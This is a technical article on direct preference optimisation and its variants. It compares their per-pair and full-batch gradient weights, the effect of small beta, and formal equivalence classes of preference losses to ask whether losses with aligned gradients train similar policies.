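# Do preference-optimisation losses with similar gradient directions train similar policies?

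## Preference losses, their gradients, and what "similar" can mean

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts a language model using judgements about which of two responses is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a shorter alternative to a procedure that used reinforcement learning, and dozens of variants have followed. Given one pair of responses, many of these variants move the model's parameters along the same line as DPO does and differ only in the size of the move. Whether the trained models end up similar depends on what one means by "gradient" and "similar".

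### Policies, pairs and margins

A language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ gives the probability of the whole response, $\pi_\theta(y|x)$, where $\theta$ is the model's parameters. A model viewed as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt is called a *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. Whole responses have tiny probabilities, so practitioners work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. A three-token response whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has probability 0.01 and log-probability about −4.6.

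A *preference pair* consists of a prompt, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$. Human labellers made the choices in early work. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), most popular datasets now come from a strong model that rates the outputs of other models. The developers of two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, simply took the chosen responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and the rejected ones from the 0.6-billion-parameter version.

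The *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model, usually as it stood when preference training began. Against it one can measure the *margin*, which is how much more the policy has raised the log-probability of the chosen response than that of the rejected one:

$$m = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c|x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r|x)}$$

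At the start, the policy and the reference are the same model, so $m$ is zero on every pair. If training then raises the chosen response's log-probability from −40 to −38 and lowers the rejected one's from −35 to −36, the margin is 2 − (−1) = 3, although the rejected response is still more probable under the policy. The margin would also be 3 if the chosen response's log-probability had fallen by 2 and the rejected one's by 5.

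Some papers fold a scaling constant into the margin. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane, 2026) uses "margin" for the policy's own log-ratio, without a reference policy. Here, "margin" means the quantity above unless a loss leaves out the reference or divides by length.

### Where the DPO loss comes from

The older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model $r(x,y)$, which scores responses in line with the human choices. They then train the policy to earn a high expected reward without drifting far from the reference:

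$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the average of $\log \pi(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and it grows large when $\pi$ favours responses that the reference hardly ever gives. Beta ($\beta$) controls how strongly the objective penalises this divergence. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, and a policy that maximises reward without constraint tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring responses.

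If $\pi$ may be any distribution at all, the problem has an exact solution. Divide by $\beta$ and flip the sign, and the task becomes to minimise the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$. Apart from a constant, that average is itself a KL divergence, this time between $\pi$ and the distribution

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

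where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. A KL divergence is smallest when its two distributions are equal, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. In words, the ideal policy takes the reference and multiplies each response's probability by an exponential of its reward. With $\beta = 1$, one extra point of reward makes a response about 2.7 times more probable relative to its rivals. With $\beta = 0.1$ the factor is about 22,000.

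Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, which is a sum over every possible response. The trick in DPO is to turn the formula round and solve it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Now bring in the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of how people choose between two options. Under it, the probability that a judge prefers $y_c$ to $y_r$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the rewards enters. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the troublesome $\log Z(x)$ appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. What remains is $\beta$ times the margin, with $\pi^*$ in place of the policy. Put the policy under training where $\pi^*$ stood, take the negative logarithm of the probability of the choice that the judge actually made, and the result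 is the DPO loss on one pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta m)$$

Training minimises the average of this over the dataset. It needs no separate reward model and draws no samples from the policy.

The derivation assumes an ideal case in which judges follow the Bradley–Terry model, the policy can represent any distribution, and there is enough data to determine the optimum. An actual run has a fixed set of pairs, one network whose parameters are shared across all prompts, and a limited number of steps. Beta sets how strongly drift is penalised at the optimum, but in a run that stops before reaching it, beta mainly scales the margin inside a sigmoid.

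### What one step does

The gradient of a loss is a vector with one entry per parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training steps the opposite way. For DPO on one pair, the chain rule gives the step direction as

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big[g_c - g_r\big]$$

where $g_c$ is the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability and $g_r$ that of the rejected one's. The bracket is the *pair direction*. A small step along it widens the gap between the two log-probabilities. The reference policy has no adjustable parameters and so drops out of the bracket, and it survives only inside $m$. The factor in front of the bracket is the *pair weight*. It is large when the policy, compared with the reference, has moved the wrong way on this pair, and it shrinks towards zero as the margin grows.

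*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) states explicitly that every margin is zero at the start of training and that $\sigma(0)$ is one half. With $\beta = 0.1$, every pair therefore starts with a gradient weight of 0.05. The weight is about 0.012 at a margin of 20, less than 0.001 at a margin of 50, and 0.088 at a margin of −20.

Rafailov and colleagues thought the weight was very important. In their experiments, a naive version of the method without it could make the language model degenerate. So the first paper on DPO already gave a reason not to infer too much from the bracket alone.

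Most variants of DPO were designed to fix a problem with it. According to Lambert, identity preference optimisation (IPO) and conservative DPO both address overfitting, the latter by assuming that some of the labels are wrong. Lambert also describes odds-ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which saves memory by removing the reference model, and simple preference optimisation (SimPO), which averages log-probabilities over the length of a response where DPO sums them. *InSPO* (2025) adds Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which can learn from single responses marked good or bad, and R-DPO, which penalises length because models had learned to win comparisons by writing more. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) implements 51 training algorithms in one code base and compares 20 preference losses, including DPO.

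### Three things that go by the name of gradient

The usual measure for comparing directions is *cosine similarity*, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It depends only on direction, and is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. For example, suppose a model has two parameters and a dataset has two pairs, with pair directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Loss A gives both pairs weight 1, while loss B gives the first pair weight 1 and the second 0.2. On either pair alone, the two losses have cosine similarity 1. Averaged over the dataset, however, loss A steps along (0.5, 0.5) and loss B along (0.5, 0.1), so their cosine similarity is 0.83, an angle of about 34 degrees. Doubling all of B's weights would double the length of its step but leave the cosine similarity unchanged.

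The toy case contains two of the objects that papers call "the gradient". One is the *gradient on a single pair*, which is the pair direction times the pair weight. Claims that two losses have the same gradient direction are nearly always about this gradient, and a reader can check them by differentiating the two losses, without training anything.

The *full-batch gradient* is the average of the weighted pair directions over the whole dataset, and it changes during training. At DPO's first step all the pair weights are equal, so the full-batch gradient points along the unweighted average of the pair directions. A thousand steps later the margins have spread out, and pairs that the model has not yet learned dominate the average. By then two runs with different losses also have different parameters, so even their pair directions can differ, because the gradient of a log-probability depends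 on the parameters.

Training methods can also be compared by their *weight update*, the difference between the parameters at the end of training and at the beginning. This is the sum of every step in the run, each computed from a small batch and rescaled by the optimiser, so it can't be calculated from a formula for a single pair and has to be measured by training the models. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) did this for eight training methods on a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Supervised fine-tuning, which raises the log-probability of given responses, and a variant that first filters out the bad ones produced weight updates with a cosine similarity of 0.977. DPO's update was close to perpendicular to both, at about 0.06. These figures give a sense of the range of values in such comparisons, but the low one isn't evidence that DPO differs from its own variants,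 because supervised fine-tuning has no rejected response to push down.

### Three things that "similar policy" can mean

Two methods may share an *ideal optimum*, meaning that both would produce the same policy given unlimited data, a policy that can represent any distribution, and training run to convergence. For example, the DPO paper shows that adding an amount that depends only on the prompt to a reward function leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because every response to that prompt gains equally. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) uses a related notion, counting two objectives as equivalent when they imply identical preference orderings and identical best decisions. Models trained on equivalent objectives can still differ. Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF, on a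 task of writing positive film reviews. Although the two methods optimise the same objective, DPO reached a higher reward at every level of KL divergence from the reference, even when PPO had access to the true reward.

A stricter criterion is that the two trained policies give *nearly the same distribution over responses*. KL divergence measures this too, between one trained policy and the other. Suppose a prompt has only two plausible answers, and policy A gives them probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 while policy B gives them 0.5 each. The divergence from A to B is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37, while the divergence from B to A is about 0.51. Because the two directions give different values, a report of KL divergence has to state which policy the samples came from. It also has to state which prompts were used, since two policies may be similar on prompts like those in the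 training set and differ elsewhere.

In the loosest sense, which is the one most papers measure, two policies are similar if they get the same benchmark score. Suppose policy A answers questions 1 to 6 of a ten-question benchmark correctly, and policy B answers questions 5 to 10 correctly. Both score 60%, but on eight of the ten questions one is right and the other is wrong.

In Li's comparison, a half-billion-parameter model scored 33.97% on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems with 1,319 test questions, both after DPO and after supervised fine-tuning. Each version answered 448 questions correctly, but the scores don't determine how many of those questions were the same. The two versions could differ in correctness on anywhere from no questions to 896, about two thirds of the test. If their successes were independent, we would expect them to differ on roughly 590. Li's test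 also had each model produce only its most probable token at each step, so accuracy doesn't measure how the models distributed the rest of their probability.

Policies with similar output distributions also have similar scores. By Pinsker's inequality, if the KL divergence between two policies on a prompt is 0.02, their chances of answering it correctly differ by at most ten percentage points. Similar scores do not imply similar distributions, as the ten questions show. A shared ideal optimum guarantees neither similar distributions nor similar scores for models trained in practice.

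### The question

Suppose we train two copies of a model with the same reference policy and preference pairs, but with different losses whose gradients on any single pair lie along the same line. How far apart are the resulting distributions over responses, and how much of that distance could we have predicted from the loss formulas?

Researchers already draw conclusions of this kind, both that the losses are alike and that they differ. Xu and colleagues write that all pairwise preference methods differ "only in the weighting function", and include DPO, IPO, SimPO and KTO in that family. Gaikwad, also working from formulas, puts DPO, IPO and SimPO in three separate equivalence classes and KTO outside the scheme. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) builds a training method on single-pair gradients. It selects the pairs whose DPO update direction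 agrees best with an estimate of the gradient that would raise a utility function. All three start from gradients or objectives that can be written down before any training.

Xu and colleagues say that people who train models choose a loss largely by trial and error. Li points out that the papers proposing new losses test them on different base models, datasets and benchmarks, which makes their claims hard to compare. Lambert advises that the starting model and the data matter far more than the algorithm. If he is right, a team that spends a month comparing losses has mostly wasted its time, but the fact that losses share a pair direction is not enough to show that he is right.

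## Why many losses push along the same line on each pair

The shared pair direction follows from the chain rule. Take any loss that depends on the model only through the margin, and write it as $f(m)$. Its gradient on a single pair is

$$\nabla_\theta f(m) = f'(m)\,\nabla_\theta m = f'(m)\,\big[g_c - g_r\big]$$

The bracket is the pair direction. The reference drops out of it, as in DPO. Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so the pair weight is $-f'(m)$. At given parameter values, swapping one such loss for another therefore changes only each pair's weight.

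Where $f$ falls as the margin rises, the weight is positive and the step widens the gap between the two responses. Where $f$ rises with the margin, the weight is negative and the step narrows the gap. The gradients of two losses can therefore have a cosine similarity of either 1 or −1 on a pair, so "the same line" is more accurate than "the same direction".

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) writes DPO, IPO and several other losses in one general form. It makes $f$ a function of the policy's own log-ratio, $\log\pi_\theta(y_c|x) - \log\pi_\theta(y_r|x)$, and moves the reference inside $f$, so each pair has its own version of $f$. The bracket stays the same. The paper also assumes that $f$ decreases near the starting point, so training begins by increasing the log-ratio.

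Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) calculate in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* that a small DPO step on one pair changes that pair's margin, to first order, by the learning rate times the pair weight times the squared length of the pair direction. This change can't be negative when the weight is positive, but steps on other pairs can still shrink the margin.

### The weights of four losses

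*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) gives the derivatives of eleven losses in the DPO family. Three of them appear below, along with a hinge loss like the one used in sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC). Conservative DPO (cDPO) allows for a fraction $\varepsilon$ of wrong labels by mixing the DPO loss with a small amount of the same loss computed with the labels swapped. The hinge loss falls linearly as the margin grows, until it reaches zero at a threshold and stays there. IPO penalises the squared distance between the margin and a target of $1/(2\beta)$. The last three columns use $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, which puts IPO's target at 5.

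| Loss | $f(m)$ | Pair weight $-f'(m)$ | $m=-20$ | $m=0$ | $m=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$ | $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$ | 0.088 | 0.05 | 0.012 |
| cDPO | $-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\beta m)-\varepsilon\log\sigma(-\beta m)$ | $\beta\,[\sigma(-\beta m)-\varepsilon]$ | 0.078 | 0.04 | 0.002 |
| Hinge | $\max(0,\,1-\beta m)$ | $\beta$ if $\beta m<1$, otherwise 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
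| IPO | $\left(m-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$ | $\frac{1}{\beta}-2m$ | 50 | 10 | −30 |

IPO's weights are hundreds of times larger than DPO's, but the direction of the full-batch gradient depends only on the ratios between the pairs' weights. DPO gives a pair at margin −20 about 7 times the weight of a pair at margin 20, and cDPO gives it about 41 times as much. The hinge loss gives the second pair no weight. IPO pushes the first pair's margin up and the second pair's margin down.

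DPO's weight is always positive, however large the margin. cDPO's weight crosses zero at a margin of about 22 with these settings, and IPO's at 5. Between 5 and 22, IPO is the only one of the four losses that pushes to narrow the gap between the responses.

### The first step

With every margin at zero, any loss of the form $f(m)$ gives all pairs the same weight, $-f'(0)$, as DPO does. This number comes out of the average over the $N$ pairs in the dataset:

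$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -f'(0)\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[g_c^{(i)} - g_r^{(i)}\big]$$

The average on the right does not depend on the loss, so the full-batch gradients of DPO, IPO, the hinge and cDPO (with $\varepsilon$ below one half) have a cosine similarity of exactly 1 at the first step. The same holds for small batches if every loss is computed on the same batch.

The gradients do differ in length. At $\beta = 0.1$, IPO's first gradient is 200 times as long as DPO's. Under plain gradient descent, a learning rate 200 times smaller would make IPO's first step identical to DPO's. Halving $\beta$ halves the length of DPO's first gradient, which has weight $\beta/2$, but doubles the length of IPO's, which has weight $1/\beta$.

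Kruzhilov checked the DPO half of this prediction by training a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on HelpSteer3, a preference dataset, at four values of beta. The first gradient's mean absolute value per parameter, over five random seeds, rose from $4.12\times10^{-6}$ at $\beta = 0.0005$ to $1.64\times10^{-5}$ at $\beta = 0.002$, nearly the fourfold increase the formula gives. The ratio of the gradient to beta stayed constant to within about 2% across a twentyfold range of beta. This confirms the predicted length of DPO's gradient at zero margin, but the experiment didn't compare the gradient's direction with another loss's, so the claim that the directions are parallel rests on the algebra.

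The algebra holds only if $f$ is the same for every pair, and some losses in the family vary $f$ between pairs while keeping the pair direction. GAPO, also in Kruzhilov's table, uses labels with a confidence $\hat p$ and multiplies the margin by $2\hat p - 1$. At the first step, a pair with $\hat p = 0.95$ gets 4.5 times the weight of a pair with $\hat p = 0.6$. R-DPO adds a number based on the two responses' lengths to the scaled margin. This number has no gradient, so it doesn't change the pair direction, but pairs whose chosen response is longer start with less weight.

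The original SLiC loss leaves out the reference, so its margin is the policy's own log-ratio and isn't zero at the start. If the policy already assigns a much higher probability to the chosen response than to the rejected one, that pair can start beyond the threshold and have a weight of zero. The hinge in the table above avoids this because it measures the margin against the reference. Even losses that include the reference lose their common starting point of zero margin if training starts from a different policy.

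Once the margins move away from zero, the losses begin to weight pairs differently. For small $\beta m$, DPO's weight is about $1-\beta m/2$ times its initial value, while IPO's is exactly $1-2\beta m$ times its initial value, so the same change in margin changes IPO's relative weight four times as much. At $\beta = 0.1$, a pair that reaches a margin of 1 keeps 95% of its initial weight under DPO, 80% under IPO and all of it under the hinge. If all the margins rose by the same amount, every pair would lose the same share of its weight under any one loss, and the full-batch gradients would still point in the same direction. Their directions diverge because the margins spread out.

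### Two pairs at different margins

Suppose the dataset has two pairs whose pair directions are perpendicular vectors of length 1, and at some point in training their margins are 0 and 20. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO weights the pairs 0.05 and 0.0119, and IPO weights them 10 and −30. The cosine similarity of the two full-batch gradients is then

$$\cos = \frac{0.05\times 10 + 0.0119\times(-30)}{\sqrt{0.05^2+0.0119^2}\,\sqrt{10^2+30^2}} \approx 0.09$$

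The two full-batch gradients started parallel and are now about 85 degrees apart. On each pair alone, the two losses' gradients still lie along the same line, with a cosine similarity of 1 on the first pair and −1 on the second.

Most of the fall comes early, with the cosine at 0.80 when the second margin is 5 and 0.29 when it is 10. Much of the fall is also specific to IPO. At margins of 0 and 20, DPO's full-batch gradient has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with cDPO's and 0.97 with the hinge's, even though the hinge gives the second pair no weight. DPO gives that pair so little weight that dropping it barely changes the gradient's direction.

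The cosine of 0.09 also depends on the two pair directions being perpendicular. If they had been the same, IPO's weights would have summed to −20 and DPO's to a positive number, so the cosine would have been −1. The example compares the next update each loss would make to the same policy, such as a checkpoint from a DPO run. An IPO run with a target of 5 would be unlikely to reach a margin of 20.

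### Losses that score each response separately

Some losses don't use the margin alone. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, divide the field into pairwise losses, which depend on how the two responses compare, and pointwise losses, which push the chosen response up and the rejected one down without regard to the gap between them. Write $a$ for the chosen response's log-ratio, $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and $b$ for the rejected one's, so that $m = a - b$. A pointwise loss has separate derivatives with respect to $a$ and $b$, and its step on one pair is

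$$A\,g_c - B\,g_r$$

with two weights where a pairwise loss has one. It lies along the pair direction only if $A = B$.

Three pointwise losses that use the reference are noise contrastive alignment (NCA), the "Zero" form of anchored preference optimisation (APO-Zero) and calibrated DPO (Cal-DPO). Differentiating each formula gives the following weights.

| Loss | Formula | $A$ (chosen) | $B$ (rejected) | $A$ and $B$ at the start |
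|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCA | $-\log\sigma(\beta a)-\frac12\log\sigma(-\beta a)-\frac12\log\sigma(-\beta b)$ | $\beta\,[1-\frac32\sigma(\beta a)]$ | $\frac12\beta\,\sigma(\beta b)$ | $\beta/4$ |
| APO-Zero | $-\sigma(\beta a)+\sigma(\beta b)$ | $\beta\,\sigma(\beta a)\,\sigma(-\beta a)$ | $\beta\,\sigma(\beta b)\,\sigma(-\beta b)$ | $\beta/4$ |
| Cal-DPO | $-\log\sigma(a-b)+\left(a-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2+\left(b+\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$ | $\sigma(-m)+\frac1\beta-2a$ | $\sigma(-m)+\frac1\beta+2b$ | $\frac1\beta+\frac12$ |

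At the start of training, $a = b = 0$ on every pair, so the two weights in NCA, APO-Zero and Cal-DPO are equal to each other and the same for every pair. The first full-batch gradients of these losses are therefore exactly parallel to DPO's for any value of beta. At that step, gradient direction does not distinguish pairwise losses from pointwise ones.

Afterwards the pointwise losses can push off the line, which no loss of the form $f(m)$ can do. For example, two pairs can both have a margin of 20 when the chosen and rejected log-probabilities have changed by +10 and −10 on the first pair, and by −10 and −30 on the second. DPO gives both pairs the same weight. APO-Zero with $\beta = 0.1$ weights the chosen and rejected gradients by 0.020 each on the first pair, so its step still follows the pair direction. On the second pair the weights are 0.020 and 0.005, and if $g_c$ and $g_r$ are perpendicular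 and equally long, the step has a cosine similarity of about 0.85 with the pair direction.

NCA's gradient direction can turn further. Its weight on the chosen response reaches zero when $\beta a = \log 2$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the response is then about a thousand times more probable than under the reference. Beyond that point, NCA pushes the chosen response's probability down.

### When beta is small

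For a fixed policy, the margins stay the same as beta shrinks towards zero. Apart from the factor in front, DPO's weight is $\sigma(-\beta m)$, which tends to one half on every pair. IPO's weight is $(1/\beta)(1-2\beta m)$, where the bracket tends to 1 on every pair. In the pointwise losses, $A$ and $B$ approach each other, with both close to $\beta/4$ for NCA and APO-Zero and to $1/\beta$ for Cal-DPO. Each single-pair gradient therefore approaches the pair direction, and the pairs' weights become equal. This is also the situation at the first step, but a small beta produces it at a policy that has already moved.

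An early version of the paper by Gorbatovski and colleagues, from February 2025, states the single-pair part of this as a theorem. For IPO, SimPO, NCA, Cal-DPO and APO-Zero, they argue that

$$\lim_{\beta\to0}\frac{\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_X}{\lVert\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_X\rVert} = \frac{\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\lVert\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}\rVert}$$

where $X$ stands for any of the five. Their written proof loses a minus sign in the step for NCA, but the weights in the table above confirm the result. It extends to the full-batch gradient for the four losses other than SimPO, because the limiting weights don't vary from pair to pair (the average pair direction must not be zero). Gorbatovski and colleagues took the theorem to reveal "shared optimization dynamics". The version published in 2026 drops this analysis and explains the differences between methods by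 the way they handle biases that are specific to a prompt.

The word "dynamics" overstates what the limit shows, because the limit holds the policy fixed. The directions of DPO's and IPO's full-batch gradients depend on beta and the margin only through the product $\beta m$. For the earlier two pairs, with margins 0 and 20, the cosine between the DPO and IPO gradients is 0.09 at $\beta = 0.1$, 0.98 at $\beta = 0.01$ and 0.9999 at $\beta = 0.001$. But if the second margin grows to 200 while beta is 0.01, the product is 2 again and the cosine returns to 0.09. A small beta therefore keeps the gradients aligned only while the margins remain small compared with $1/\beta$.

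As $\beta$ shrinks, the pointwise losses approach equal weights on the two responses at different speeds. On the pair where the chosen response's log-probability fell by 10 and the rejected one's by 30, at $\beta = 0.1$, APO-Zero weights the chosen response about 4 times as heavily as the rejected one, and NCA about 25 times. Cal-DPO has a weight of 30 on the chosen response and −50 on the rejected one, so it pushes the rejected response back up. At $\beta = 0.01$, the ratio of the chosen weight to the rejected weight is 1.02 for APO-Zero, 1.35 for NCA and 3 for Cal-DPO.

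Practitioners use betas this small. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned each method on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the best values were 0.003 for DPO and APO-Zero, 0.001 for IPO, and 0.0003 for NCA and Cal-DPO. At these values, the chosen and rejected weights on the pair above differ by less than 3% in all three pointwise losses. The limit would then describe the losses well, at least while log-ratios stay in the tens. Yet the pairwise and pointwise groups of tuned models had different benchmark scores. Perhaps the log-ratios grew much larger than that, as a low beta allows, or perhaps small differences in direction added up over the run, but we can't tell which from the gradient formulas alone.

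### What turns the pair direction

Any loss that depends on the model only through the log-probabilities of the two responses gives a step of the form $A\,g_c - B\,g_r$ on a single pair. Yuan and colleagues derive this form from a general loss that applies a separate function to each log-probability and then compares the results. If the slopes of the two functions differ, $A$ and $B$ also differ, and the step no longer points along the pair direction $g_c - g_r$.

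How far the step turns from the pair direction, $g_c - g_r$, depends on how similar $g_c$ and $g_r$ are. If they are equally long and a loss doubles the weight on the chosen response, the step is $2g_c - g_r$. Its cosine similarity with the pair direction is 0.95 when $g_c$ and $g_r$ are perpendicular, but only 0.57 when their cosine similarity with each other is 0.9. In the second case, most of $g_c$ cancels against $g_r$ in the pair direction, and the extra copy of $g_c$ restores the cancelled part. According to Yuan and colleagues, the dot product of the two gradients grows as the responses share more of their tokens, so a modest change of weights may matter most on pairs of near-identical responses.

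**Length normalisation.** SimPO's per-token averages, taken without a reference, give the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\pi_\theta(y_c|x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\pi_\theta(y_r|x) - \gamma\right)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $\gamma$ is a margin that the chosen response has to win by. The bracket in the gradient becomes $g_c/|y_c| - g_r/|y_r|$. With a chosen response of 100 tokens and a rejected one of 300, the chosen gradient counts three times as much as the rejected one, relative to DPO. With equal lengths the line is the same as DPO's, but the length still affects the full-batch gradient, because a pair of 50-token responses gets six times the factor of a pair of 300-token responses. No value of beta removes these differences. The small-beta theorem therefore covers SimPO only if the responses in a pair are equally long,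 or if one divides by length in DPO as well.

SimPO also lacks the common first step, because it has no reference model and so its margins aren't zero at the start. Gorbatovski and colleagues found $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$ best for Mistral 7B. With those values, the factor in front of the bracket starts at 1.10 for a pair whose chosen response is ahead by 0.4 per token, and at 1.72 for a pair whose chosen response is behind by 0.4.

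Xu and colleagues claim that pairwise methods differ only in their weighting function. This is exactly true of DPO and IPO, but not of the other two methods they name, because SimPO changes the bracket and KTO scores each response separately.

**Odds ratios.** ORPO compares the odds of the two responses. Let $P$ be the length-normalised probability of a response, which is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The odds are $P/(1-P)$, and the loss is

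$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log P_c - \lambda\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{P_c}{1-P_c} - \log\frac{P_r}{1-P_r}\right)$$

with $\lambda$ setting the strength of the comparison. The gradient of the log-odds is the gradient of $\log P$ divided by $1-P$. If $P$ were the probability of the whole response, it would be so close to zero that the division changed nothing. A geometric mean is much larger. When it is 0.8 for the chosen response and 0.5 for the rejected one, the divisions multiply their gradients by 5 and 2, so the comparison pushes hardest on whichever response the model already finds more predictable.

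Gorbatovski and colleagues multiplied the log-odds by a coefficient beta in both ORPO and aligned supervised fine-tuning (ASFT), a pointwise loss built on the same odds. As beta shrinks, the gradients of ORPO's comparison term and the corresponding part of ASFT align. Their direction still differs from that of DPO's gradient because the factors of $1/(1-P)$ remain.

Some losses weight the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses unequally, which moves the step off the pair direction. Pointwise losses do this implicitly once training is under way. Other losses do it on purpose, often to stop the chosen response from losing probability. DPOP, a variant of DPO, adds a penalty when the chosen response's log-probability drops below its value under the reference model. The penalty gives the chosen gradient extra weight. Without it, DPOP takes the same step as DPO on that pair. DPOP can therefore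 follow the pair direction on only some of the pairs in a dataset, and which pairs those are can change during training.

**An added supervised term.** ORPO's first term, $-\log P_c$, is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response. Yuan and colleagues report that contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) and SLiC also add a term that raises the chosen response's log-probability. The full SLiC loss therefore doesn't follow the pair direction, although its hinge does. If the added term is $-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_c|x)$, where $\alpha$ sets its strength, it adds a constant $\alpha$ to the weight on the chosen response's gradient. When such a term with $\alpha = 0.05$ is added to DPO with $\beta = 0.1$, the chosen response has twice the weight of the rejected one at the first step, about 5 times at a margin of 20, and about 76 times at a margin of 50. The ratio grows because DPO's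 own weight shrinks towards zero while the supervised term's weight stays constant. On pairs that the model has learned well, the combined loss does little more than supervised fine-tuning.

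## When two objectives count as the same

Some researchers have tried to prove whether two training objectives are the same. Their results conflict over group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the reinforcement-learning method behind DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model. One paper proves that GRPO is not equivalent to DPO, while two others argue that it is. Both sides can be right because they define "equivalent" differently, but neither definition covers the policy that a finite training run produces.

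### A standard form for preference losses

Gaikwad's procedure, called Opal, treats an objective as a way of computing a comparison score $\Delta(y,z)$ for any two responses to a prompt. The score is positive when the policy, by the method's own measure, favours $y$ over $z$. In DPO it is beta times the margin. Three operations build up the score:

- *Add* attaches a number $\phi(y)$ to each response and changes the score to $\Delta(y,z)+\phi(y)-\phi(z)$. DPO's reference policy enters this way, with $\phi(y)=-\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$.
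- *Reweight* multiplies the score by a positive number.
- *Link* passes the score through a function $g$.

An objective has a standard ("canonical") form if it meets three conditions. Transitivity requires that $\Delta(y,z)=\phi(y)-\phi(z)$, where $\phi$ assigns a single number to each response. Three responses are enough to test this. If $\Delta(a,b)=2$ and $\Delta(b,c)=1$, then $\Delta(a,c)$ must be 3, and if it is only 2, no choice of $\phi$ will reproduce the scores. Pair-independence requires Reweight to have the same value for every pair of responses to a given prompt. Monotonicity requires the Link function to be strictly increasing or strictly decreasing.

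When all three hold, the Adds merge into one by summing, the Reweights by multiplying and the Links by composition. The result is

$$\text{Add}[\Phi]\;\circ\;\text{Reweight}[w(x)]\;\circ\;\text{Link}[g],\qquad \sum_y \Phi(y)=0$$

Requiring $\Phi$ to sum to zero removes an ambiguity, since adding 5 to every response's number would change no comparison. A program converts the form into a short code, and methods with the same code count as equivalent. When a condition fails, Opal produces a counterexample, which Gaikwad calls a witness.

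Gaikwad applied the procedure to 33 methods, some from the older literature on ranking search results. Of these, 25 reduce to a standard form, with 14 different forms among them. Ten methods, including DPO and cDPO, share one form. SimPO and ORPO share another, and IPO has a different form from either. At least eleven of the 25 have a form that no other method shares.

The remaining eight are classified as irreducible, three of them (PPO, ReMax and RTO) only because they don't score pairs of whole responses, so Opal doesn't apply. The other five break pair-independence: GRPO, KTO, RLOO (a leave-one-out relative of GRPO), weighted preference optimisation (WPO) and binary classifier optimisation (BCO).

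According to Gaikwad, equivalent methods rank responses the same way and have the same optimal policy, but their gradients can differ in size and they can converge to different parameters. An appendix to the paper contains the stronger proposition that equivalent objectives have gradients of the same sign at every policy. DPO and cDPO contradict this, because at large margins DPO still widens the gap between the responses while cDPO narrows it.

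### Same form, different optimum

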